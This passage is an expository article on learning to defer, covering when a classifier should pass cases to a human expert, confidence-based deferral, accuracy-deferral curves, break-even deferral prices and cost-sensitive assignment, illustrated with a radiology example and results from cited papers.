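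The gain also depends on the order of the answer options. When the order was random instead of fixed, Laya's gain at 30% fell from 15 points to 7. All these figures are for a larger model with no time limit. It writes about 1,300 tokens per decision, far too many for a game that requires a decision every half second.

Laya's confidence works as a deferral score because it is high in fights and low at exits. The model is right on 98% of questions where it should fight and on none where it should leave through the exit. Within any one kind of situation, its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was still good enough for deferral because Qwen3.6 could help in the situations that Laya handles badly.

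### When is low confidence a good enough reason to defer?

Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out the best possible deferral rule for a cascade of two models. The rule defers a case when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for deferring. For a fixed deferral rate, this means ranking cases by the difference between the two chances, whereas deferral by confidence ranks them by the first model's chance alone.

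The two rankings give the same accuracy at every deferral rate if they put the cases in the same order. They do whenever the expert is equally accurate on every case, like the radiologist who is right on 95% of scans of any kind, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the order.

The condition also allows some variation in the expert. The radiologist may be worse on scans that the program finds hard, as long as her accuracy falls more slowly than the program's. Deferral by confidence fails when the expert's accuracy follows a different pattern from the classifier's. Suppose the program is right on 60% of scans with faint shadows and the radiologist on 55%, while on scans taken at an odd angle the program is right on 80% and the radiologist on 98%. Deferral by confidence sends her the faint shadows first, which loses about 5 right answers per 100 scans, while sending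 her the odd angles would gain 18.

Jitkrittum and colleagues built an extreme version of this. Their first model could recognise all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the second, a larger network, on every image from the 119 dog classes plus a varying share of the other images. When they trained it on all of the other images, deferring by the first model's confidence worked about as well as using any other deferral score. When they used only 4% or 2% of the other images, the second model became a dog specialist. Deferral by confidence still sent it non-dog images on which the first model had low confidence, and scores that took the second model into account reached higher accuracy.

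They found the same failure in two other conditions. In one, they gave random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes. The first model had low confidence on those classes, but the second did just as badly on them, so those deferrals were wasted. In the other condition, most classes had 50 training images and the rest had 500, while the test set had equal numbers of images from each class. The second, larger model did better on the rare classes, so those were the right ones to defer, but the first model's confidence did not identify them well enough.

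Taking the expert into account is hard in a cascade. The obvious score is the second model's confidence minus the first's, but calculating it requires running the second model on every case, which a cascade is meant to avoid. The second model's confidence can also be misleading. According to an appendix to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, the dog specialist can be highly confident about images that contain no dog.

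Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a solution that adds a small network whose only input is the first model's output. They ran both models once on a set of labelled cases and trained the network to predict where the second would be right and the first wrong. After training, the network can score new cases without running the second model. It beat deferral by confidence in all three difficult conditions, most clearly with the dog specialist when few images were deferred.

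The extra network can overfit its training cases. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other images, its errors were harder to predict, and one version of the network, though very small, did well on its training data but poorly on the test set. A hospital with only a few hundred recorded readings from its radiologist might do better to use the classifier's confidence alone. If the classifier's output doesn't help predict the expert's errors, the extra network can at best learn her average accuracy, and it then ranks cases in the same order as confidence does.

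Researchers still hold this view of confidence. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) say that simple scores can fail when experts are specialised or the data changes. One version of their own score gives more weight to labels on which the expert does well, so it favours deferring a case when the doubt concerns those labels. They report that it is competitive with common methods and holds up better when they corrupt the data in different ways.

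### What did introducing deferral change?

A hospital that uses a deferring classifier may want to know what the deferrals achieved. Palomba and colleagues treat this as a causal question, like asking how a new drug affected the patients who took it. They compare the expert's answer on each deferred case with the answer the classifier would have given. The average difference is the effect of deferral on those cases.

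Under policy A, the program would have been right on 40 of the 100 deferred scans and the radiologist is right on 95, so the effect is 55 percentage points. Under policy B, the program would have been right on 280 of the 400 deferred scans, or 70%, and the radiologist is right on 95%, so the effect is 25 points. Sending every scan to the radiologist has an effect of 10 points, the difference between the radiologist's 95% accuracy and the program's 85%.

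Most papers instead report the rise in system accuracy over the classifier alone. Palomba and colleagues prove that this rise equals the deferral rate times the effect on the deferred cases. The rise is 0.40 × 25 = 10 points for policy B and 1.00 × 10 = 10 points for sending every case to the radiologist. The same rise can therefore come from a moderate number of very useful deferrals or a large number of less useful ones.

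The gain over random deferral is likewise the deferral rate times the amount by which the effect on the deferred cases exceeds the expert's average advantage (E − C). For policy A, this is 0.10 × (55 − 10) = 4.5 points, as before.

Palomba and colleagues measured these effects on five datasets, using the most accurate of seven deferral methods on each. On CIFAR-10H, deferring every image raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, since people were only slightly better than the classifier. When the system deferred a tenth of the images, deferral raised accuracy on those images by 26.5 points. This added about 2.7 points to the system's overall accuracy, more than deferring everything would. On a hate speech dataset, the corresponding effects were 1.9 and 29.5 points.

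A set of galaxy photographs gave a different result. When the system deferred more than 30% of them, the measured effect was negative, meaning that people did worse on the deferred images than the classifier would have. At 20% and 10% deferred, the effects were 6.8 and 9.6 points, and system accuracy was higher than with no deferral. Neither effect was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of effects they had tested, and they concluded that deferral would not improve on full automation here. That conclusion may be too strong, because an effect can be real without being statistically significant. In their chest X-ray data, deferral clearly helped with male patients, and the smaller positive effects for female patients could also be real, though they were not statistically significant.

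All of these effects use the classifier's decisions as the baseline. That baseline suits one of the researchers' two examples, an online platform that already moderates posts automatically and now sends a few to people. In their other example, doctors at a hospital used to diagnose every patient, and the new system gives some cases to a program. The hospital's new system should be compared with the expert alone. If the radiologist used to read every scan with 95% accuracy, policy B leaves accuracy unchanged and policy A lowers it by 4.5 points, even though both look like improvements when compared with the program.

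The hospital can't measure that effect on all the scans the program kept, because the radiologist no longer reads them. It can still compare scans just above and just below the threshold. This comparison assumes that the accuracy of both the program and the radiologist changes smoothly with the deferral score there, which data can contradict but never confirm.

Such a comparison can also show which way to move the threshold when accuracy is the only concern. On artificial data, with 40% of cases deferred, the expert was 48.5 points more accurate than the classifier on borderline cases, so deferring more would have helped. With 80% deferred, the expert was 35.6 points less accurate on them, so the system was deferring too much. System accuracy was highest with 50% to 60% deferred, where the difference was close to zero. On the four real datasets, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish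 from zero, partly because few test cases lie near any one threshold.

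## When does one deferral policy beat another whatever a deferral costs?

A hospital can choose its threshold once it knows what a deferral costs. Researchers who compare deferral methods usually don't know this cost, which will differ between the hospitals that use their work. But some comparisons come out the same at any reasonable cost, and a researcher can recognise them by counting the right and wrong answers each policy keeps.

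### How to draw an accuracy-deferral curve

An engineer needs a set of test cases with their correct answers, the classifier's answers and the deferral scores. She sorts the cases by score, highest first, and calculates the classifier's accuracy on all of them. Then she defers the cases one at a time from the top of the list to the bottom, recalculating accuracy on the remaining cases each time.

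Suppose the program reads seven of ten scans correctly, and its three errors come first, third and seventh in the order of deferral.

| Scans deferred | Answer just deferred | Right among the kept | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 1 | wrong | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 2 | right | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 3 | wrong | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| 4 | right | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 5 | right | 4 of 5 | 80% |
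| 6 | right | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 7 | wrong | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The curve jumps each time the program defers a wrong answer and dips slightly each time it defers a right one. With thousands of cases, these changes are too small to see, except near the right-hand end, where few cases remain. After the tenth deferral the program has no answers left, so its kept accuracy is undefined (0 divided by 0).

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, set this last value to 100% by convention, so that all their curves meet in the top right corner. If the program's most confident answer happened to be wrong, its kept accuracy would be 0% just before that corner, where only that answer is kept. System accuracy, by contrast, is defined at 100% deferral, because the expert answers every case. The curves that Soen and colleagues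 plot run from the small model's accuracy at 0% deferral to the expert's accuracy at 100%.

Other papers use different axes. Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, call accuracy-rejection curves the state of the art for comparing classifiers with a reject option, and note that the horizontal axis can equally show the share of cases accepted. A risk-coverage curve has this share, called coverage, on its horizontal axis and selective risk, 1 − A, on its vertical axis in place of kept accuracy, so lower curves are better. Policy B, which defers 40% of cases and has 95% kept accuracy, would appear at 60% coverage and 5% risk.

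Nadeem and colleagues drew their curves to test the common assumption that the most accurate classifier on all cases is also the best when it may reject some. They compared five types of classifier on real and simulated measurements of gene activity, raising the rejection rate in steps of 0.2 percentage points. In one simulation with 10,000 test cases, a support vector machine was right on about 87% of all cases and a random forest on 85%, but the random forest was more accurate when both rejected half of the cases. In other comparisons, two classifiers were equally accurate on all cases, but their accuracies diverged as they rejected more.

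When two curves cross, each classifier is more accurate at some deferral rates. Nadeem and colleagues sometimes read a crossing as a win for one classifier, which seems too strong unless the user has ruled out the rates where the other is more accurate. Their practical advice is sounder. Someone who knows the acceptable deferral rate should choose the most accurate classifier at that rate, and someone who needs a certain accuracy should choose the classifier that reaches it with the fewest deferrals.

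Curves still cross in recent work. In Soen and colleagues' curves, which are averaged over 11 runs, an older two-stage method did well on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, as long as it deferred less than about 30% of the images. Above that rate it did much worse than one version of their own method.

### A test that needs no price

Let ρ be the total cost of one deferral, measured in errors, including the work of handling the case and the chance that the expert gets it wrong. At ρ = 0.2, five deferrals cost as much as one wrong answer that the program sends out unchecked. Condessa and colleagues assume that ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ were negative, the hospital should defer every case, and if ρ were above 1, it should defer none, because a deferral would be worse than a certain error.

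Under this assumption, the cost of a deferral doesn't affect which policy is better in three situations. For example, policy A defers 100 of the 1,000 scans and classifies 810 of the rest correctly and 90 incorrectly.

- **Equal deferrals.** A rival that also defers 100 scans wins if it keeps more than 810 right answers, since it must then keep fewer wrong ones.
- **Equal right answers kept.** A rival that also keeps 810 right answers wins if it defers *more* scans. If it defers 130, it keeps only 60 wrong answers. The 30 extra deferrals have all replaced errors, and a deferral never costs more than an error.
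- **Equal wrong answers kept.** A rival that also keeps 90 wrong answers wins if it defers fewer scans. If it defers 70, it keeps 840 right answers, 30 of which policy A would have paid the radiologist to read again.

All of these follow from a more general rule. Let K be the share of all cases that the classifier keeps and gets right, and u the share that it keeps and gets wrong. It defers the remaining 1 − K − u, so the average cost per case is

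u + ρ(1 − K − u) = (1 − ρ)u + ρ(1 − K).

When ρ is between 0 and 1, neither ρ nor 1 − ρ is negative, so lowering u or raising K never increases the cost. One policy is therefore at least as good as another for every ρ in this range if it keeps no more wrong answers and no fewer right ones.

Conversely, a policy can beat its rival at every ρ only if it passes both parts of the test. At ρ = 0, deferrals are free and the cost is u, so a policy that keeps more wrong answers than its rival does worse. At ρ = 1, a deferral costs as much as an error and the cost is 1 − K, so a policy that keeps fewer right answers does worse.

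This is a case of *Pareto dominance*, which means one option is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one. Here the measures are how many right answers and how many wrong answers each policy keeps.

Policy A keeps 810 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and policy B keeps 570 and 30. Neither dominates the other, because A keeps 240 more right answers and B keeps 60 fewer wrong ones. A is cheaper if a deferral costs more than a fifth as much as an error, and B is cheaper if it costs less.

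The two deferral scores compare differently from the two policies. At both 100 and 400 deferrals, A's score gave the higher kept accuracy, so it keeps more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If A's curve is also at least as high as B's at every other deferral rate, the hospital has no reason to use B's score, because for every point on B's curve, A's curve has one at the same deferral rate that is at least as good whatever a deferral costs.

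Condessa and colleagues also identify which operating points are better than a given one at some deferral costs and worse at others. The table applies their method to policy A.

| Scans a rival defers | It beats policy A at every price if its kept accuracy is above | It loses to policy A at every price if its kept accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 81.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 150 | 95.3% | 89.4% |
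| 400 | impossible | 85.0% |

The region where the better policy depends on the deferral cost widens quickly as the deferral rates move apart. A rival that defers more than 190 scans can't beat policy A at every deferral cost, because it has fewer than 810 scans left to get right. Policy B, with 400 deferrals and 95.0% accuracy, is well inside this region.

The test treats every error as equally bad. Fischer and Wollstadt show how this can mislead when one class is rare or more important. They classified 147 adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. When the classifier rejected many cases, accuracy on the rest rose, but recall, the share of one class that the classifier recognises, fell. Where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, the two kinds of error should be counted separately. One policy then beats another at any deferral cost up to that of the milder error if, among the cases it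 doesn't defer, it has no more missed cancers, no more false alarms and no fewer right answers.

Using a single ρ also means assuming that the expert is equally reliable on the cases each policy sends her. If her answers are on record, a researcher can avoid that assumption by counting her errors directly and letting c be only the cost of handling a deferral. The cost per case is then (1 − S) + cd, where S is system accuracy and d is the deferral rate. If one policy's S is at least as high as another's and it defers no more often, it is at least as good for every c ≥ 0.

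Under this version of the test, policy B dominates sending all 1,000 scans to the radiologist, because it is just as accurate and needs fewer readings. Among the four training methods that Cao and colleagues compared on the CIFAR-10H photographs, their own had the lowest system error and the lowest deferral rate. If those results hold up on new images, their method is the best of the four whatever a deferral costs.

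### Is a point higher up and further left always better?

Most papers plot kept accuracy against the deferral rate, and readers treat a point higher and further left as better. This differs slightly from the test above. Suppose one policy defers none of 1,000 scans and is right on 90% of them, while another defers 500 and is right on 89% of the rest. The first policy's point is higher and further left, but it gives 100 wrong answers and the second gives only 55.

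The next table gives the total cost of each policy in errors, along with the cost of deferring every scan.

| Full price ρ | No deferral, 90% right | Half deferred, 89% right | Everything deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| 0.09 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 155 | 200 |

When ρ is below 0.09, the policy that defers half of the scans costs less than the one that defers none, even though it looks worse on the plot. But at those values of ρ, deferring every scan costs less than either.

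This is true of any such pair. The cost per case can also be written as

ρ + (1 − d)(1 − A − ρ),

where the first ρ is the cost of deferring everything. A policy improves on deferring everything only if its error rate on the kept cases, 1 − A, is below ρ. If the higher, further-left policy manages this, it saves at least as much on each kept case as its rival does, and it keeps more cases, so it wins. The rival can win only when both error rates are above ρ, and the hospital should then let the radiologist read every scan.

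A hospital with too few radiologists can't do that, but it still has a better option than the policy with 89% accuracy. It can use the program that is right on 90% of scans and defer half of the scans at random. On average, this keeps 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, while the 89% policy keeps 445 right and 55 wrong. The usual reading of the plot is therefore correct, provided the hospital can defer extra scans at random and the expert does equally well on whichever scans she receives.

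The same argument supports the advice to choose the curve that reaches a required accuracy with the fewest deferrals. Followed literally, this advice leads to more errors in total than a policy that defers more, because the chosen policy answers more cases at the same error rate. Deferring extra cases at random would remove the difference.

### Which points may a straight line join?

Deferring extra scans at random mixes a policy with one that defers everything. A hospital could mix any two policies by tossing a coin for each scan to decide which policy handles it. The table shows the average result of tossing a fair coin between no deferral and policy B, with the radiologist right on 95% of deferred scans as before.

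| | Right kept | Wrong kept | Deferred | Kept accuracy | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 850 | 150 | 0 | 85.00% | 85% |
| Policy B | 570 | 30 | 400 | 95.00% | 95% |
| Fair coin | 710 | 90 | 200 | 88.75% | 90% |

Every count for the mixture is halfway between those of the two policies. Its undetected error rate is therefore 9%, halfway between 15% and 3%, and its system accuracy is 90%, halfway between 85% and 95%. Its kept accuracy is 88.75%, which is below the midpoint of 90% because kept accuracy is a ratio and the less accurate policy has more weight in it. Of the 800 scans that the mixture keeps, 500 come from the policy with no deferral and 300 from policy B.

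On a plot of u or S against the deferral rate, a straight line between two policies shows what the hospital would get on average by mixing them. On a plot of kept accuracy, the mixtures fall below the line whenever the policy that defers more is also more accurate on the cases it keeps. In *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, Hanczar (2019) points out that researchers commonly draw error-rejection curves with straight lines, which makes classifiers look better than they are. He derives a corrected interpolation.

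The mistake hardly matters if the points are 0.2 percentage points apart, as in the curves of Nadeem and colleagues. It can be large when a paper reports only a few deferral rates. In the worst case, a straight line joins the program's 85% accuracy at no deferral to the 100% plotted by convention at full deferral. Reading from that line gives a kept accuracy of 92.5% with half the scans deferred, but deferring half at random leaves it at 85%.

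Mixing also shows that some policies are never the best choice even though no single rival dominates them. Suppose policy C defers 200 scans and keeps 700 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Deferring nothing doesn't dominate policy C because it keeps more wrong answers, and policy B doesn't because it keeps fewer right ones. But the coin toss between those two keeps 710 right answers and 90 wrong ones, which beats policy C on both counts.

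The hospital can use one of the two policies alone instead of tossing the coin. The cost of the mixture is the average of their costs, so whatever the price of a deferral, at least one of them costs no more than the mixture, and therefore less than policy C. In the same way, any policy that lies above a line between two others on a plot of u costs more than at least one of them at every price.

### Methods that must be retrained for every point

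So far, each curve has come from one classifier and one ranking. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons why this can fail. Some methods let the engineer control the deferral rate only indirectly, such as through a penalty for rejecting, and the engineer finds out afterwards how many cases a setting rejects. Others train the classifier and the rejector together, so changing the rate can require retraining both.

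Condessa and colleagues had two programs for labelling the pixels of an aerial image. One labels the whole image, ranks the pixels by confidence and can then immediately reject any share of them. The other treats "classifier failure" as an extra class when it uses neighbouring pixels to decide each label. Its users can't set the rejected share in advance and must repeat the whole computation for each new setting. They therefore recommend measures that a researcher can calculate from a few operating points, without a complete curve.

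When each setting requires new training, each point on the plot belongs to a different system, which may make different mistakes even on the cases it keeps. A line between two such points on a plot of u or S still shows the average results of choosing between the systems at random, but the hospital would need to run both. The line doesn't show how a system trained at an intermediate setting would perform.

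Soen and colleagues avoid the problem by training a single scorer and moving only its threshold. Their proofs cover only one deferral cost and its matching threshold at a time. They acknowledge that sweeping the threshold goes beyond those guarantees, but report that the method works well across deferral rates.

Researchers who have many training runs often show only the *Pareto front*, the runs that no other run dominates. Adding runs can improve the front but never worsen it, so a method with a thousand runs has an advantage over one with twenty. Some of that advantage may be luck, especially if researchers use the same test cases to select the front and to measure it.

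In an early example of a front that needed closer examination, Madras and colleagues compared learning to defer with ordinary rejection learning on two datasets, one of which they used to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They varied the penalty for deferring and the weight given to fairness, and took the median of five runs at each setting. Their main plots show fronts of accuracy against fairness, defined as having similar false positive rates and similar false negative rates across two groups.

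Such a front doesn't show the deferral rate. The expert in this experiment was a simulated decision-maker with extra information about each defendant, and it was wrong on 24% of cases, compared with 29% for a baseline classifier. A system could therefore gain up to five points of accuracy just by passing on more defendants. A run that deferred nearly everyone and a run that deferred hardly anyone could be next to each other on the front.

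In an appendix, Madras and colleagues divided the runs into those with low, medium and high deferral rates and drew a separate front for each group. Learning to defer still did better than rejection learning among runs with similar rates, so a difference in deferral rates probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. The benefit was much larger among runs that deferred often. Madras and colleagues suggest that the benefit came mainly from fairness, since the decision-maker was already accurate.

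Three groups control for deferral rate only coarsely, because a run near the top of a group can still gain accuracy by deferring more than a run near the bottom. A stricter version would treat the deferral rate as a third measure and remove a run only if another was at least as accurate, at least as fair and deferred no more. This would leave far more runs on the plot and make it harder to read.

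In another experiment, they set fairness aside and plotted system accuracy against the deferral rate. The simulated decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, because the researchers had reversed 30% of its decisions on younger defendants. Learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at each deferral rate they compared. Roughly the first 40% of deferrals raised the accuracy of learning to defer, whereas with rejection learning the first tenth of deferrals helped little more than the last. On those results, rejection learning would not be the better choice at any handling price.

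## How does the price of a deferral change which policy is better?

Policy A defers 100 of the 1,000 scans and leaves 90 errors among the rest. Policy B defers 400 and leaves 30. Neither dominates the other, so the choice depends on the full price ρ, the number of errors equivalent to one deferral. A policy's loss per case is u + ρd, where u is its undetected error rate and d is its deferral rate. Over 1,000 scans, the loss is 90 + 100ρ errors for policy A and 30 + 400ρ for policy B.

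### Chow's rule

The policy with the lowest expected loss is Chow's rule, from 1970, which defers a scan when the program's chance of error on it exceeds ρ. The expected loss is the chance of error if the program answers and ρ if it defers. Of two scans with error chances of 0.03 and 0.45, the program should defer only the second at ρ = 0.20 and neither at ρ = 0.50.

The best threshold equals the price ρ only if the program's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the program gives some scans a 10% chance of error but is wrong on 30% of them. If ρ is 0.20, a threshold of 0.20 would keep those scans, even though their error rate is higher than the price of deferring them. An engineer with labelled test cases can correct for this by moving the threshold until the error rate among scans near it equals ρ.

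When there are only two possible answers, a program with accurate probabilities never has more than a 0.5 chance of error, because it would otherwise give the other answer. It should therefore never defer when the price of a deferral is more than half an error. Yet the program's answers were wrong on 60 of the 100 scans that policy A deferred. That can happen only if the program is badly overconfident on those scans or chooses among more than two diagnoses.

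If the expert can make mistakes, the choice also depends on her accuracy. Let p be the program's chance of being right on a scan, q the radiologist's, and c the handling price. The expected loss is 1 − p if the program keeps the scan and c + 1 − q if it defers, so deferral is better when q − p exceeds c, as Jitkrittum and colleagues found for cascades. Soen and colleagues give a form of this rule that works for any measure of loss. At c = 0.10, the program should defer a scan if its chance of being right is 80% and the radiologist's is 98%. It should keep a scan if the chances are 60% and 65%, even though it is less sure of that one.

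The same handling fee can therefore lead to very different full prices. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that sorts news stories into four classes and can consult three simulated experts. Each expert is always right on two classes and guesses on the others, and a consultation costs 0.1. The researchers divide the expert's total cost by 1.1 so that it never exceeds 1, the cost of a classifier error. A deferral then costs 0.09 if the expert knows the class and 0.77 on average if it guesses. In the hardest test, the classes each expert knows change during the run, so the full price of deferring the same kind of story changes too. Dividing by 1.1 also lowers the cost of every deferral by 9% relative to a classifier error, which a reader comparing results across papers could easily miss.

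### The break-even price

Two policies cost the same when u(A) + ρd(A) = u(B) + ρd(B). Solving for ρ gives the break-even price:

ρ = (u(A) − u(B)) / (d(B) − d(A)) = (0.09 − 0.03) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.20.

Policy B defers 300 more scans than policy A and leaves 60 fewer errors, so it makes five extra deferrals for each error it removes. It is the better policy if one error is worse than five deferrals. The table gives the total loss, measured in errors per 1,000 scans.

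| Full price ρ | No deferral | Policy A | Policy B | Everything deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 110 | 110 | 200 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 120 | 150 | 300 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 150 | 270 | 600 |

The hospital should defer every scan if the price of a deferral is below 0.05, use policy B from 0.05 to 0.20, use policy A from 0.20 to 0.60, and defer nothing above 0.60. Policy B is better than deferring nothing as long as the price is below 0.30.

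If the radiologist is right on 95% of any group of scans, ρ = c + 0.05, and the break-even handling price is c = 0.15. Comparing system accuracy gives the same answer. Policy B produces 45 more correct diagnoses than policy A (950 against 905) and requires 300 more readings. At six minutes a reading, the extra readings take 30 hours, or 40 minutes for each additional correct diagnosis. The hospital should prefer policy B if it considers preventing one wrong diagnosis worth more than 40 minutes of a radiologist's time. Preventing a missed pneumonia seems worth that much time, though preventing an error that the next doctor would notice anyway perhaps is not.

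The break-even handling price depends on the radiologist's accuracy. If she is right on 99% of the scans she receives, it rises to 0.19. If she is right on only 80%, it falls to zero, because she and the program would each read 240 of the 300 extra scans correctly, so policy B gains nothing even if her time is free.

At a price of 0.10, policy B is better than policy A, but A's deferral score can give a lower total than B's policy does. Policy B's total is 70 errors, counting each deferral as 0.10 of an error. If the engineers kept A's score and moved its threshold to defer 400 scans, they would leave 20 errors and the deferrals would add 40, for a total of 60. A low price is a reason to defer more scans, and the engineers can do that with either score.

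### Relative optimality and classification quality

Condessa and colleagues express the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1, which they call relative optimality, β. If K is the share of all cases that a policy keeps and gets right, then for policy B relative to policy A

β = 1 + 2(K(B) − K(A)) / (d(B) − d(A)) = 1 + 2(0.57 − 0.81) / 0.30 = −0.6.

A value of 1 means that all the extra deferrals removed errors, and −1 means that they all removed right answers. Condessa and colleagues prove that the policy with more deferrals has the lower total cost when ρ is below (β + 1)/2, which is 0.20 here. Relative optimality is the break-even price on a different scale. They used it on their aerial image to find the price above which labelling every pixel would have a lower total cost than rejecting a given share of them.

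Classification quality, their measure that credits right answers kept and errors deferred, seems to avoid the question of price. But if C is the classifier's accuracy with no deferral, a little algebra turns it into

Q = 2 − C − 2(u + d/2).

The expression in brackets is the cost per case at ρ = 0.5. C is the same for policies that share a classifier, so ranking them by classification quality means ranking them by cost when the price of a deferral is half that of an error.

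| | Classification quality | Cost at ρ = 0.5 | Cost at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 87% | 140 | 100 |
| No deferral | 85% | 150 | 150 |
| Policy B | 69% | 230 | 70 |

A hospital that chose by classification quality would rank policy B last, even if the hospital's own price were 0.1, which would make policy B the cheapest of the three. Choosing this way amounts to setting ρ = 0.5. With the 95% radiologist, that means a handling price of 0.45, which values a wrong diagnosis at about 13 minutes of her time. According to the paper's correction for other prices, policy B is cheaper if its classification quality exceeds policy A's by more than (2ρ − 1) times the difference in deferral rates. At ρ = 0.1 this threshold is −24 points, so policy B is cheaper than policy A even though its classification quality is 18 points lower.

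The measure is less reliable for comparing different classifiers, because C then differs too. In the aerial-image test with 50 extra labelled pixels, rejection had slightly higher classification quality than retraining. But the published accuracies imply that retraining did slightly better at ρ = 0.5, with 13.5 errors per 100 pixels against 14.1. The program that rejected pixels was less accurate to begin with, so it had more errors to reject, and rejecting them raised its classification quality.

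The *AA-Omniscience* index for language models uses the same price without this problem. Before scaling, it equals 1 − 2(u + d/2), which does not include C.

### A price, a cap or a required accuracy

Hospital managers may find it easier to say how many scans the radiologists can take, or how accurate the program must be, than to name a price for a deferral. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three specifications lead to the same kind of policy. Given the true probabilities, the best policy uses the classifier that would be best without deferral and defers the cases whose expected error is above a threshold. The specifications differ in how the engineer finds the threshold and in what happens when the scans get harder, for example during a flu epidemic.

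| The hospital states | The engineer sets the threshold | If scans get harder |
|---|---|---|
| a price ρ | equal to ρ | the program defers more |
| a cap on deferrals | as low as the cap allows | the program makes more errors on the scans it keeps |
| a required kept accuracy | as high as that accuracy allows | the program defers more |

If a program must be 95% accurate, it usually defers the fewest scans by deferring only those whose chance of error is above a threshold well over 5%. Its easiest scans may have almost no chance of error, so it can keep some scans with more than a 5% chance and still average 95%.

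A cap on deferrals amounts to a price per deferral. Suppose the hospital can defer at most a share D of its scans, and we raise an imaginary price k per deferral until the cheapest policy, with undetected error rate u, defers exactly D. Any rival within the cap, with error rate u′ and deferral rate d′, must satisfy u′ + kd′ ≥ u + kD, because it can't be cheaper at price k. Since d′ is no larger than D, u′ can't be smaller than u. The cheapest policy at price k therefore also makes the fewest undetected errors within the cap. Mathematicians call k a Lagrange multiplier, and Soen and colleagues describe the deferral cost c in the same way, crediting Franc and co-workers.

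A researcher who reports a deferral rate therefore implies a price. For the virus classifier of Das and colleagues, about a fifth of the cases on either side of the chosen threshold were errors, so their deferral rate makes sense at a price of roughly 0.2. This estimate is loose because it rests on only nine errors.

When several cases have the same score, the cap may fall in the middle of the group. Franc and colleagues then defer some of the tied cases at random. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows that if a policy must treat identical cases identically, finding the best way to fill the cap can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects under a weight limit. Allowing random choices removes that difficulty.

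Charusaie and Samadi also handle several limits at once, such as a cap on deferrals and a maximum error rate for one class. Each limit has its own multiplier, which sets the penalty for adding to the limited quantity. For each case, the policy compares the chance of being right under every possible decision, after subtracting that decision's penalties. With a cap alone, the rule is again to defer when q − p exceeds k. A multiplier of zero means the limit makes no difference. For example, A's score with the 95% radiologist gives a system accuracy of 96.0% at 400 deferrals and 95.0% at 1,000, so a hospital that could defer every scan would be more accurate if it left some of that capacity unused.

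The equivalence applies to the best policy for each request, so it doesn't help the hospital choose between two finished policies. A deferral cap of 10% rules out policy B and a required accuracy of 95% rules out policy A, but a price per deferral lets the hospital compare the two.

### When errors have different costs

So far, every error has counted equally. Suppose instead that a missed pneumonia has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.25 and a deferral 0.1. If a scan shows pneumonia with probability p, the expected loss is p for answering "no pneumonia" and 0.25(1 − p) for answering "pneumonia". Both exceed 0.1 when p is between 0.10 and 0.60, so deferring is better for scans in that range.

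A scan with p = 0.15 falls inside this range, but one with p = 0.75 does not, because its expected false-alarm cost is only about 0.06. The program is less certain about the second scan, with a 25% chance of error against 15%, so no threshold on its uncertainty would defer the first and keep the second. Different error costs can therefore change which cases a program should defer first, as well as how many. Franc and colleagues' rule still applies if the engineer replaces the chance of error with the expected cost of the best available answer.

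Experts also have limits that a single price doesn't reflect. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that a fixed charge for consulting each expert works badly when experts keep different schedules and take days off. Their method, DeCCaF, sets no such charge. It learns from past decisions how likely each expert is to be right on a given case, and a solver then assigns a whole batch of cases so that each expert receives their quota.

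They tested it on a public set of a million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model, set to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, raised alerts. A second classifier and nine simulated analysts shared the alerts in roughly equal parts. The researchers gave a missed fraud a penalty of 1 and tried three penalties for a false alarm, which were 0.057, a fifth of that and five times that. At 0.057, about 18 false alarms are as bad as one missed fraud.

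The comparison methods were random assignment with the same quotas and one-versus-all, an older approach that trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each alert to the best analyst with capacity left. Each setting had 25 variations in training data and quotas. The costs below are in missed frauds per 100 alerts.

| Legitimate cases flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random | One-versus-all | DeCCaF | DeCCaF beat random in |
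|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 14 of 25 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 25 of 25 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 25 of 25 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 22 of 25 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 24 of 25 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 25 of 25 |

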